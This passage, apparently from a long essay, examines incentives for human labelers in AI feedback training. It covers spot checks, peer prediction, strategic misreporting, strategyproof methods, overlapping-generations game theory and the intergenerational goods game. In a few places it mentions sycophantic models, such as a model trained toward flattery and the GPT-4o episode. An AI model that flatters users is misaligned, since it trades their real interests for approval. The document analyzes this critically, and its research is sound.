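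One solution is to test a sample of the work. Suppose a company has a trusted answer for one comparison in ten and pays a bonus when the labeler matches it. A careful labeler always matches, and one who guesses matches half the time. A labeler who guesses therefore loses an average of a twentieth of the bonus per comparison, so the bonus must be at least $100 to justify a check that costs the labeler $5. The company pays the bonus on one comparison in ten, so the average cost is $10 per comparison, some of which it could recover through lower base pay.

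Labelers can adapt to such tests. If the bonus depends on a pass mark, a labeler can save effort by aiming just above it, and longer tests help the company less than ordinary statistics would suggest. Liu and colleagues compared this with a bonus that rises steadily with the test score. With n test questions, the company's loss from not seeing effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the pass mark and 1/n under the steady bonus. Quadrupling the number of questions therefore cuts the loss by a little over half with a pass mark and by three-quarters with a steady bonus.

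What labelers learn to do depends on where the trusted answers come from. In the work on golden questions, researchers chose the comparisons on which an existing reward model was most certain. In most of the six datasets, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most certain. In an experiment with 90 people on the research platform Prolific, these questions separated accurate from inaccurate labelers better than obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option." But such a test rewards agreement with a model trained on earlier labelers' judgments. If those labelers overrated confident-sounding answers, a new labeler who correctly marked one down could lose the bonus.

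Unpaid users have no bonus to lose, so a company can only decide how much to trust them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing a user answers from two models, one of which the company already knows to be better. Users who often prefer the worse model get less weight in training, or none. This method also measures users against a judgment the company has already made.

### Paying labelers for agreement

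When a company has no trusted answers, it can pay labelers according to one another's reports. Economists call this peer prediction. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a version for pairwise comparisons. One labeler compares answers A and B, another compares C and B, and a third compares C and A. Each report s is +1 if the labeler picks the answer named first, and −1 otherwise. The labeler who compared A and B receives

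$$s_{AB}\,s_{CB} - s_{AB}\,s_{CA}$$

A labeler who finds A better than B has some evidence that A is strong and B is weak. Other people are then more likely to prefer C to B than C to A, so the formula pays the labeler for matching the report that compares C with B and charges for matching the one that compares C with A. Suppose the labeler honestly picks A, and the others pick C over B and A over C. The labeler earns 1 unit for matching the first report and 1 for not matching the second, for a total of 2, whereas picking B would have cost 2 units.

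Chen and colleagues prove that each labeler does best by reporting honestly when the others do, and that labelers cannot earn more by all settling on some other strategy. They assume that every labeler's opinion is a noisy reading of the same underlying quality, and that labelers have nothing else to base their reports on.

Real labelers can also see which answer is longer. Suppose honest labelers judge each pair correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another, and every quality ranking of the three answers is equally likely. Honest labelers then earn 0.24 on average. If everyone instead picks the longer answer, their reports never contradict one another, and they earn 0.67 on average for almost no work.

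Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved a general version of this result. In their main example, students grade one another's essays and can coordinate their grades on length or formatting without reading the essays. They recommend comparing a random share of reports with a trusted evaluator's and paying a flat amount for the rest. This requires fewer trusted evaluations than adding them to any peer-prediction scheme their proof covers.

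The experimental evidence is mixed. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which online workers played a peer-prediction game repeatedly and could see their potential earnings. They soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more, while people with no incentive to be truthful were more honest. Repeated play probably made coordination easier. Gao and colleagues cite other experiments in which participants told the truth.

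Even when peer prediction works as intended, it rewards judgments that fit those of other labelers. A labeler who knows that a soothing answer will mislead people, but that most other labelers like it, can expect to lose money by giving it a low rating.

### How misreporting can pay

A provider who cares how the model behaves may have a reason to lie that a bored labeler lacks. Whether lying helps depends on how training combines the reports of people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the training data, such as the identity of the person who made it. They proved that standard training on comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, which takes its name from an old voting rule:

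$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of possible answers, |𝒜| is the number of answers, and p(a, b) is the probability that a randomly chosen labeler picks a over b. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to appear, so real training follows the rule only roughly.

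If every labeler compares every pair of answers, ranking by Borda count is the same as ranking the answers by how many comparisons they win. Suppose three labelers judge four answers. Labelers 1 and 2 rank them A, B, C, D, and labeler 3 ranks them B, A, C, D.

| Answer | Points from labelers 1 and 2 | Labeler 3, honest | Total | Labeler 3, misreporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | **8** | 0 | 6 |
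| B | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 | **7** |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the labelers report honestly, A ranks first. Labeler 3 can put B first instead by lying in only two of six comparisons, claiming to prefer C and D to A.

This is harder in practice because the labeler has to guess how others will judge and which answers are close, and one person among thousands rarely changes the result. Many paid labelers do not know which company's model they are training. An expert whose rubric applies to every attempt at a task has a better opportunity to influence the result, as does an organized group of users. The theoretical results prove that an incentive exists, but they do not show that labelers act on it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

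### The price of ruling manipulation out

A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that two research methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. One of them tries to maximize the labelers' total benefit. In the paper's example, answers have two features, which could be detail and caution. The first labeler values only detail, and the second values only caution. Answer a has half a unit of each, and answer b has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no caution. If both labelers report honestly, the method chooses a, because its total benefit is 1 and b's is 0.75. But if the first labeler pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail, the apparent total for a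 falls to 0.5 and the method chooses b. This raises the first labeler's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers the true total from 1 to 0.75.

Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed a case in which one strategic labeler makes the model almost worthless to the group, no matter how many honest labelers there are. The strategic labeler fakes a strong preference for a feature that nobody cares about but that happens to accompany the answer the labeler wants.

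Ruling out manipulation can greatly reduce the total benefit to labelers. With k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case, however much data it has. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under this theorem, a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance and can select any of three or more options must always follow one fixed voter. Suppose that voter is one of 100 labelers, and their favorite answer is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, while another answer is worth nearly 1 to all 100. The rule then delivers a total benefit of about 1 when almost 100 was possible.

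To avoid this result, the researchers restrict the kinds of problem that can arise. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), separately estimates how much each labeler values each feature of an answer, then takes the median for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the behavior that does best under the least favorable medians consistent with the data. Experimenters have similarly used medians to stop a few greedy people from deciding how much a group takes from a shared pool.

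A median limits the effect of exaggeration. If five labelers value caution at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the median and the average are 3. If the labeler who values it at 5 claims 500 instead, the median stays at 3 but the average rises to 102. The algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can still give someone a small reason to lie. The bound on what a labeler can gain is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve the bound.

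These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Each labeler's preferences must be a weighted sum of known features. The developer must be able to adjust every feature independently, which is hard to believe for qualities such as thoroughness and brevity. The developer must also record who made each judgment, rather than pool labels anonymously, and collect enough varied comparisons from every labeler. To conclude that the result is good for the public, the paper also assumes that the labelers are representative of the population the model should serve.

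### Honest labelers and absent users

Strategyproofness is a condition on the people who submit reports. Later users submit none and so cannot misreport, which means a method can be strategyproof while giving them no weight.

Under random dictatorship, the developer draws one labeler at random and follows that person's reported preference. Labelers gain nothing by lying, because a report has an effect only if the person who gave it is drawn. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds for any odds the developer sets, as long as the odds don't depend on the reports. Labelers are therefore still truthful when later users have no chance of being drawn.

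The paper finds that RLHF is closely related to this lottery. On average, a model trained on pooled comparisons affects people's welfare as if it picked a labeler at random for each question and copied that person's choice. If 70 out of 100 labelers prefer a reassuring reply to a blunt one, the copying procedure produces the reassuring reply 70% of the time, even if nine out of ten later users would be better off with the blunt one. As Wojtowicz and colleagues point out, a company already sets the odds by choosing who joins the labeling pool.

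Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that RLHF of this kind gives labelers no reason to lie, which seems to contradict the Borda example. The results differ because the models use the scores differently. In the Borda example, the developer looks for the single best answer, so a false vote for C over A can help B. In their setting, the model chooses between pairs of options with probabilities that reflect the labelers' choices. A false vote for C over A then makes it choose C over A more often, which the labeler doesn't want. Their result also requires that labelers make no random errors, that users ask the same mix of questions as labelers see, and that preferences are weighted sums of fixed features. Developers usually train a language model toward the highest-scoring answers, so the Borda example is probably closer to practice.

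Hiring more labelers from among people alive and reachable today gives a more precise estimate of what those people want. Future users benefit only where they want the same things. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats labelers as a sample from a population and proves that majority decisions by a large enough sample come close to the best result for that population. Halving the error takes a little over four times as many judgments.

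Even people who give feedback can lose when everyone answers honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks its current customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of them have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, so they each lose 1 unit of benefit, while each of the others gains 50. The average benefit of including the information is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2, but answers that include it lose 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not how much it matters to them. The researchers prove that, when people differ in ways the data do not record, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. So giving future users votes in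 proportion to their numbers would not always protect those with the most at stake.

A developer can protect people directly by setting a floor below which nobody's benefit may fall. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a method that maximizes total benefit while respecting such a floor, and they tested it on 2,387 people's judgments of chatbot answers. Under RLHF, some participants were worse off than with a model that chose at random. The floors limited this harm but lowered the average benefit. A developer could set a floor for later users too, but somebody would have to estimate what those users want. The proofs of truthfulness don't apply to that person, who could be mistaken or could present their own preferences as those of later users.

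### The developer as a stand-in

One reply is that later users don't need separate representation because the developer already represents them. It chooses the labelers, writes their instructions and sets their pay, and it wants people to keep using its products. In the $5 example, even a self-interested developer profits from paying for the check if it can collect more than a twentieth of the $100 through subscriptions and other revenue. If it has to use the spot checks described above, which average $10 per comparison, it must collect more than a tenth.

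This is a good answer to indifference among labelers. A firm that expects to sell future models is also a kind of long-lived owner, so it has a reason to look beyond the current model. It can also follow up on outcomes or rewrite a rubric that rewards the wrong thing, which no individual labeler can do.

The argument is weaker when the developer's interests differ from those of later users. Suppose one change to the training would give later users $100 of benefit but bring in no revenue, because they would never notice it. Another would make the model more flattering, which does users $100 of harm but raises revenue by $10 because they enjoy it. A developer that cares only about profit would choose flattery. Flattery could plausibly raise revenue, since just over half the people in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues chose to continue with the flattering AI. The developer also has little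 financial reason to consider people who never become its customers, such as the sister of a man who took a chatbot's advice not to apologize to her.

A developer in this position would write instructions that favor flattery. Better pay and more accurate tests would then harm later users, because careful, honest labelers would follow those instructions more reliably than careless ones.

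## Overlapping-generations theory: when selfish people invest in successors

A labeler who leaves a project for good has little to gain from the people who come later. Members of a lasting organization may have more to gain, because they stay long enough to meet some of their replacements. Economists study this with overlapping-generations models, in which people's lives or careers start and end at different times, so each cohort meets only the ones just before and after it. In some of these models, selfish people invest in things that will benefit only their successors. But this happens only under particular conditions, which most data work seems far from meeting.

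### Cooperation among people who come and go

According to the folk theorems of game theory, selfish people who deal with one another repeatedly can keep up almost any arrangement that benefits them all, because anyone who cheats gains once and then loses the others' cooperation. The original versions assume that nobody ever leaves. If everyone left on the same known date, cooperation could break down. Nobody would have a reason to cooperate on the last day, so nobody would have anything to lose by cheating the day before, and so on back to the start.

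Staggered departures can prevent this, as Cremer showed in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986). *Working and Shirking*, by Dickson and Shepsle, gives a simple version. Suppose ten people join a group each year and stay for three years, so the group has 30 members. A member who works for a year gives each of the 30 a benefit of 1 but loses 15 through the effort. Nobody would work for their own share alone, but if all 30 worked, each would have a net gain of 15 every year.

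Now suppose that members work in their first two years and rest in their third, and that if anyone breaks this custom, nobody ever works again. Twenty people work each year, so every member receives 20. A second-year member who works gets 20 − 15 = 5 this year and 20 next year, a total of 25. A second-year member who shirks gets 19 this year and nothing afterward. First-year members have even more to lose, because following the custom gives them a total of 30.

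The custom could not require work in the third year, because a third-year member would then earn 15 by working and 29 by shirking, and would be gone before anyone could retaliate. The year of rest also makes the second year's work worthwhile. Cremer similarly found that an organization can do best by giving its youngest workers the hardest tasks.

Longer stays make more cooperation possible. With three-year stays, everyone would gain if all members worked, as long as the work cost each of them less than 30, but no custom of this kind can last if the cost is above 21. With ten-year stays and 100 members, these limits are 100 and 91.

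Kandori (1992) proved a much more general result in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*. Members can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome if they live long enough and overlap for long enough. They need the overlap, which is the time the same people spend together before one is replaced, to punish breaches or reward good conduct. Long lives make the final stretch, when people are hard to motivate, a smaller share of the whole. If nothing can motivate people in their last two months, those months are half of a four-month stay but only a twenty-fourth of a four-year one.

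Salant (1991), in *A repeated game with finitely lived overlapping generations of players*, and Smith (1992), in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*, also contributed to this theory, which depends on patience as well as time. Kim and Morooka (2024) note in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* that Kandori assumed people value later payoffs as much as immediate ones, and that Smith's results apply to people who nearly do. A labeler on a six-week contract who needs this month's rent is far less patient than either assumption requires.

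Even a stable, patient workforce would not necessarily do anything for later users. *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods* (Rangel, 2003) points out that in these models people's actions affect only those alive at the time. Future members of the 30-person group will benefit from joining a group in which people work, but nobody is making anything for them now. Cooperation among labelers could also harm outsiders. If labelers review one another's work, the threat of losing their colleagues' approval could sustain a custom of approving work unread just as well as it could sustain a useful custom.

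### Forward goods and backward goods

In Rangel's model, people can benefit their successors. A forward good is something one generation pays for and only later generations enjoy, such as an environmental program whose benefits take decades to arrive. A backward good is something later generations pay for and earlier ones enjoy, such as a pension that current workers fund.

In the model, one person enters each period and lives for three periods, young, then middle-aged, then old. Only the middle-aged person makes decisions. They choose how much to spend on a forward good, f, and on a backward good, b, for the person who is now old.

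Without the backward good, a selfish person spends nothing on successors. Their predecessors have already decided which forward goods they will enjoy, and nobody can take those away. Anything they spend benefits people who can do nothing in return. Everyone after them is in the same position, so nobody ever provides the forward good, however valuable it would be.

The backward good changes this because the middle-aged person will soon be old and will want it. The next person can then provide it only to those who supported their own elders and also invested in successors. Rangel proved that selfish people can keep up such an arrangement if, and only if, in every period

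$$V(w-b-f)+B(b') \ge V(w)+B(0)$$

Here w is the decision-maker's lifetime wealth, and V is the benefit they get from the wealth they keep. The next person will spend b′ on the backward good for the decision-maker, and B is the benefit the decision-maker gets from it. The left side is what the decision-maker gets by cooperating, and the right side is what they get by keeping all their wealth and receiving nothing in old age.

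Suppose V is linear, so that a unit of wealth is always worth one unit of benefit. (Rangel assumes that extra wealth is worth less and less, but the logic is the same.) If the backward good costs 3 and is worth 10 to the person who receives it, the condition becomes

$$w-3-f+10 \ge w, \quad \text{so} \quad f \le 7$$

If a pension leaves a selfish person 7 better off, they will pay up to 7 for successors in order to keep it. Without a backward good, meaning a benefit like the pension that successors provide to their elders, a person who has w and spends f on successors is left with w − f. They will spend f only if w − f ≥ w, so f has to be zero.

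The punishment is easy to carry out because someone who withholds the backward good from an old person who broke the rule saves 3 and stays in good standing, as long as they still provide the forward good. They then receive their own backward good, and cooperation resumes after one period.

The condition does not depend on the forward good's value to successors. In the example, people could keep paying 6 for something worth only 2 to their successors, but could not be induced to pay 8 for something worth 1,000. Rangel found that the investment's risk and the delay before it pays off make no difference either. The limit depends on how much today's decision-makers stand to lose. A more generous backward good doesn't always raise the limit. If raising its cost from 3 to 6 increases its value only from 10 to 12, the gain from cooperating falls from 7 to 6.

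People may also benefit directly from investing in successors. When Rangel added such a benefit to the model, people invested a little even without a backward good, but too little unless the two goods were linked. The same analysis applies if people like the thought of their successors having the good. The problem disappears only if each person cares about their successor's overall welfare, and through it about everyone who comes later, so that the family or organization acts like one person who never dies. Rangel thought the limited evidence favored the narrower kind of altruism.

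### When voters decide, and when a law guarantees the pension

Many people decide public policy together, so Rangel also studied majority voting. In this version, people live for nine decades, work from their 20s through their 60s, and then draw a pension for two decades. Five working cohorts pay the tax that supports two retired ones, so a retiree receives two and a half times what each worker pays.

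Suppose workers pay 10 per decade, retirees receive 25, and interest is 20% per decade. In today's money, voters in their 40s still have about 25.3 to pay and can expect 26.5 back, so they gain about 1.2 from keeping the system. Voters in their 50s gain about 13.5. Voters in their 20s and 30s lose, but the other five adult cohorts support the pension. Voters aged 40 to 79 will also support a forward good, as long as it costs each adult no more than about 1.2 and they expect future voters to cut their pensions if it fails. People in their 80s always vote against the forward good because they won't be there for the next decision.

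The margin is thin. At 50% interest per decade, voters in their 40s lose from the pension system. Four of the seven cohorts still support the pension, which is enough, but only three support the forward good. The forward good would pass if people over 50 were twice as likely to vote as younger people, because its three supporting cohorts would then cast six of every eleven votes. Rangel drew the surprising conclusion that an older electorate can be better for future generations, though only because older voters have more to lose if the system collapses.

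A guaranteed pension can weaken the incentive to invest. In the linear example, suppose a law requires everyone to spend 1.5 on the old person, and this spending provides 6 of the total benefit of 10. Voluntary cooperation then adds a benefit of only 4 at a cost of 1.5, so the most that people will pay for the forward good falls from 7 to 2.5. If the law guarantees the whole backward good, that maximum falls to zero.

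A required minimum for the forward good has the opposite effect. If everyone must pay at least 2, a person who stops cooperating saves less, and the maximum rises from 7 to 9. But Rangel notes that present voters have a reason to guarantee their own pensions and no comparable reason to bind themselves to pay for successors.

### What the next person has to know

All this assumes that people can see everyone's past actions. *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* (Bhaskar, 1998) showed that with even mild limits on knowledge of the past, selfish people cannot sustain transfers to their elders if everyone follows a definite rule rather than choosing partly at random. According to Rangel, these transfers fail even if the only limit is that each person sees a fixed number of predecessors' actions. If people can't sustain backward goods, those goods can't support forward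 goods either.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dov decide in that order whether to help the person before them, and each sees only the last two decisions. Cleo sees what Ana and Ben did. Dov, who will decide whether to help Cleo, sees what Ben and Cleo did. Dov can't react to Ana's decision, so Cleo has no reason to take it into account. By the same reasoning, everyone responds at most to the latest decision. Dov will therefore respond only to Cleo's decision, whatever Ben did, so Cleo has no reason to take Ben's decision into account either. As a result, nobody's choice depends on earlier decisions, and helping doesn't make a person more likely to be helped.

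Dov has to know whether Cleo refused to help Ben out of selfishness or because Ben deserved it. That depends on whether Ben had a good reason for what he did to Ana, and so on into a past that Dov can't see. Random choices can solve this problem, because someone who is exactly indifferent between helping and not helping may as well respond to the past. Bhaskar found that this solution fails if people's preferences vary slightly at random, since they are then almost never exactly indifferent. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, similarly found that cooperation fails in certain classes of games if new entrants see only recent history.

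A short record can sustain cooperation if it reveals what kind of person someone is. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025), everyone has one interaction when young and one when old. Exploiting a cooperative partner when young leaves a mark that only the next partner sees. Some people are honest by nature, and they cooperate with anyone whose record is clean and no one else. This gives selfish young people a reason to keep a clean record. A clean record is also evidence of honesty, because honest people never acquire a mark.

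Erasing records weakens this incentive, and if every mark disappears before the next interaction, all the selfish young people cheat. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) studies people who can erase their own records. For some games, it describes a cooperative arrangement in which newcomers cooperate with established members, who no longer cooperate with anyone. This arrangement can last only if people expect to stay long enough to benefit from being established.

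People who care about their successors still need reliable records of the past. *A “Super” Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2006) studies families whose members each live for one period and value both their own payoffs and their descendants'. If everyone can see the past, they behave exactly as players who live forever would. But if each person learns about the past only from a private message from their predecessor, families can get stuck with payoffs lower than the other players could force on them in a single round. After some events, a person cannot credibly tell their successor what the successor needs to know, so people living in the same period act on conflicting beliefs about the past. This can happen with three or more families, even when family members care about their descendants almost as much as themselves.

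### What a labeler could receive in return

Careful feedback, such as the $5 fact check that is worth $100 to later users, is largely a forward good. In Rangel's model, the person who pays for a forward good later needs something that successors can withhold. A typical labeler is paid within days or weeks and has no further dealings with anyone who uses the AI model. Under Rangel's condition, a selfish labeler would therefore invest nothing, even if the check were worth $100,000 to later users.

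Deferred pay could give the labeler something to lose, but passing money between cohorts of labelers would not be enough. If each cohort pays $10 to the previous one and receives $10 from the next, nobody gains from keeping the system going, so the threat of exclusion doesn't motivate anyone. A backward good has to be worth more to the person who receives it than to those who provide it. An outside payer could solve this problem. The obvious candidate is the AI company, which earns money from later users and, unlike people who don't exist yet, can promise a bonus by contract.

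The labeler also has to expect to collect the bonus. With the spot checks described earlier, a $100 bonus was needed to justify a $5 check. If the company pays six months later and the labeler thinks they have only an even chance of still having an account by then, the bonus has to be $200. Platforms that close accounts without giving a specific reason make any promised bonus worth less to labelers. A payment made regardless of quality may be fair to the labeler, but like a guaranteed pension, it gives them no reason to take more care.

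The company could also wait and reward the whole group if the model turned out well. Rangel's voters respond to a collective reward of this kind. Their ballots are secret, and future voters react only to the result. But he assumes that everyone votes as if their vote were decisive and that voting takes no effort. Careful labeling takes time, and one labeler among a thousand could skip the checks with almost no effect on the outcome. A group reward would therefore have to be very large, or the group very small.

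Reputation looks more promising because providing it can take little of a reviewer's time. If an experienced reviewer spends $1 worth of time on an honest reference that brings a careful labeler $20 in better work, $19 is left to reward care. If each labeler later becomes a reviewer, the arrangement is close to Rangel's chain, in which people support those who came before them and expect the same from those who come after. It also resembles Cremer's career path, in which the hard work comes at the beginning.

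However, the reviewer would need a record of who made each judgment, what information and instructions they had, and what happened when people relied on the answer. The record would also have to include the reasons for earlier refusals to recommend someone, so that a later reviewer could tell a deserved refusal from a careless one. It would have to follow the labeler across platforms, because a labeler could otherwise escape a mark by opening a new account. Secret projects and code names make such a record harder to keep, and a company that pools judgments without names cannot keep one.

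The people who keep labelers' records also decide what counts as good work. If a client wants soothing answers, labelers would build a good reputation with that client by approving them, just as they would earn a bonus by following a bad rubric. Reputation helps later users only if it depends partly on how the answers turned out.

Continued use of the system is a third possible incentive. A labeler gains a negligible amount from a slightly better model, but access to the model could motivate them if it depended on the quality of their work. Suppose a year's subscription costs the company $50 to provide and is worth $200 to the labeler. The $150 difference could support a fair amount of careful checking. But the offer would do little to motivate a labeler who can get a similar model free or has no use for the system.

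All three rewards suit experts who return for project after project better than people who do a few hours of comparisons. They could also reach ordinary users, who often keep their accounts for years, but a user who taps thumbs-up once a month is unlikely to plan for a reward.

### The shareholder argument

Rangel contrasts governments and families with companies with tradable shares. A shareholder who plans to sell next month still has a reason to care about profits ten years from now, because the buyer will pay for them. Suppose an AI company expects that spending $10 million on better feedback would add $2 million to profits in each of the next ten years. At an interest rate of 8%, those profits are worth about $13.4 million today. If investors understand this, the company's value rises by about $3.4 million as soon as it commits to the spending, so even an owner who is about to sell gains.

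A company can therefore have a longer time horizon than anyone who works for it, and it need not wait for a future generation to reciprocate. This advantage over a pool of temporary labelers strengthens the case for treating the developer as a stand-in for later users, at least when better feedback leads to products that people will pay more for.

Rangel's explanation is that a company can exclude people from the benefits of its investments. Profits go to shareholders in proportion to their shares, so nobody can receive them without buying shares. But people can benefit from cleaner air without buying a share, and the same is true of many effects of AI feedback. A lawyer's client benefits when the lawyer's chatbot cites real cases, even though the client doesn't pay the AI company. When a model's accurate answers end up in a competitor's training data, the competitor's customers benefit too.

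Rangel's *How to Protect Future Generations Using Tax Base Restrictions* (2002, published in a journal in 2005) examines the limits of asset prices. In this model, the present generation owns all the land and will sell it to the next one. Suppose it can spend $100 on a project that would save the next generation $150 in taxes. If the government taxes land, buyers will pay $150 more for land with the lower tax bill, and the sellers profit by $50. If the government taxes income instead, buyers spend only part of their tax savings on land. If they spend 30%, land prices rise by at most $45, so the sellers don't invest.

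Now suppose the project gives the next generation something it values at $1,000 but saves it no taxes. Buyers will enjoy the benefit whether or not they pay more for land, so the price doesn't change. The sellers therefore spend nothing on the project, even under the land tax. Rangel allows for exceptions when a project changes how much people want land, as a new road might. Even then, the price reflects the change in demand for land, not the project's total value.

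For an AI company, the closest equivalent of a tax saving is a cost that its future owners avoid, such as relabeling a dataset or withdrawing a faulty model. Investors who can foresee such costs will pay more for a company that has prevented them. They have no financial reason to pay more for a company whose chatbot gives advice that spares its users' relatives a quarrel. If the law made the company pay for some kinds of harm to outsiders, those harms would also affect its price. How much a company considers later users' welfare therefore depends partly on the law.

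Investors also have to be able to tell careful feedback from cheap feedback. This is hard to do from outside the company, and the effects on users may take years to appear. If investors can't tell, they won't pay more for the company, and an owner who sells early gains nothing from spending the extra $10 million. User satisfaction is easier to observe, but it can be badly misleading, as the GPT-4o episode showed.

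A rival with a more reliable model gives a company a reason to improve its own. But when several companies make the same improvement, competition may push down prices and pass most of the benefit on to users, which leaves each company with less to gain from paying for the improvement.

Companies may still consider effects that share prices don't reflect, even at a cost to their profits, because their founders and employees have values of their own. But that is altruism rather than a response to the share price.

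### Which of the possible outcomes will people reach?

The theory describes which arrangements selfish people could sustain, and there are usually many. In the linear example, any forward investment from 0 to 7 can last. A custom in which everyone supports the old and nobody invests in successors can also last. Rangel found cases in which nobody invests because the custom makes their pension depend on not investing, even though each person would benefit directly from their own investment. In the 30-person group, nobody will work if nobody expects anyone else to.

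Expectations can decide between these outcomes, even when the people, payoffs and records are the same. In Li and Lukyanov's model, suppose 60% of people are honest, and cheating a cooperative partner yields three times the payoff of cooperating with them. When selfish young people meet someone with a clean record, there are then two stable outcomes, one where they all cooperate and one where none do. If they expect more than about 24% of their selfish peers to cooperate, they move toward full cooperation. If they expect fewer, cooperation collapses.

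Dickson and Shepsle considered letting members vote on which custom to follow. The newest and oldest members want a custom that requires as much work as the group can sustain, the oldest because they no longer have to do any. Members near the end of their working years may prefer a custom that lets them stop sooner. A vote can settle the matter, but it reflects the interests of the people present.

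A rule could also link forward and backward goods directly. Rangel suggested a constitutional requirement to spend a minimum amount on future generations for every dollar spent on the elderly. This would prevent the old from getting pensions while successors get nothing, as long as the minimum were not so large that voters preferred to give up the pensions. Somebody would still have to adopt the rule and resist repealing it. Rangel saw little sign that voters made the link themselves, since public debate did not seem to connect pensions to the environment.

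The theory therefore predicts poorly how labelers would respond to a new system of references or deferred bonuses. They might come to expect that careful work will be rewarded, or conclude from the first missed payment that it won't. Laboratory games between successive groups can at least show which customs people adopt when the rules are clear and the payments are certain.

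## The intergenerational goods game and the effect of median voting

In Rangel's model, selfish people invest in their successors only to get something back. The intergenerational goods game, a laboratory game that Hauser, Rand and colleagues introduced in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), removes that motive. Each group plays once, never meets the next group and receives nothing from it, so players have no selfish reason to leave it anything.

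### Five players and a pool of 100 units

Five strangers share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take no more than a set threshold in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next five people. If they take more, it stays empty and every later group gets nothing. Each group is one player generation. After its turn, a random draw decides whether another group follows. In the main version, the threshold was 50 units and the chance of another group was 80%, so a game lasted five player generations on average.

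Each unit was worth 5 cents, so a player could earn up to a dollar on top of a 50-cent fee. An equal share of the threshold is 10 units, and a player who takes only that much earns 50 cents less than the maximum. A group that takes everything earns 100 units and leaves nothing for later groups. If every group takes 50 units, together they earn 50/(1 − 0.8) = 250 units on average.

The players were US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. They probably resembled low-paid AI labelers more than the students in many economic experiments do. About half of those who tried the quizzes on the rules failed, and the researchers excluded them from the results.

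When players chose freely, 68% took 10 units or fewer, but the pools still collapsed. Of 20 games, 18 continued to a second generation, and only four of those groups started with a full pool. The pool was full for two groups in the third generation and none in the fourth.

A minority of people caused most of the depletion. If four people take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is depleted. If 68% of people take exactly 10 and the rest take 20, the chance that five strangers all take 10 is 0.68⁵, or about 15%. The actual success rate among the 20 first groups was 20%.

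### What the vote changed

Under median voting, each player proposes an amount and everyone receives the middle amount. If three people propose 10 and two propose 20, all five get 10 and the pool survives. Hauser and colleagues started another 20 pools under this rule, and all 20 stayed full until their games ended.

Part of the improvement is arithmetic. The group now needs three restrained players instead of five. If each player proposes 10 with probability p and 20 otherwise, the chance of at least three proposals of 10 is

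$$P = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

With p at 68%, a pool has an 81% chance of surviving each generation of players. That is much higher than 15%, but only about 12% of pools would survive ten generations.

People also chose differently when they voted. The share who proposed 10 or less rose to 88%, which raises P to almost 99% and survival over ten player generations to about 87%.

Hauser and colleagues attribute the change to conditional cooperators, people who will give something up for others if enough of the group does the same. Without a vote, such a person may see no point in holding back unless all four of the others do. If each of them has a 68% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 21%. Under median voting, two of the four are enough, and the chance that at least two hold back is 90%. The vote also gives everyone the same amount, so nobody gains from another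 member's restraint.

Voting also makes generosity cheaper. Without voting, a player who takes 10 instead of 20 always loses 50 cents, even if someone else has already ruined the pool. With voting, when all proposals are either 10 or 20, a vote for 10 costs the player money only if the other four are evenly split, and in that case it saves the pool. Some of the extra cooperators may have been responding to this lower cost rather than to reassurance about the others.

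The researchers then made cooperation less attractive by lowering the threshold or the chance that another group would follow. The last column below gives the share of all groups that sustained the pool, counting those that inherited an empty pool as failures.

| Rule | Threshold | Chance of another group | Pools sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 50 | 80% | 6% |
| Median voting | 50 | 80% | 100% |
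| Median voting | 50 | 70% | 94% |
| Median voting | 50 | 60% | 89% |
| Median voting | 40 | 80% | 81% |
| Median voting | 30 | 80% | 71% |
| Partial voting | 50 | 80% | 32% |

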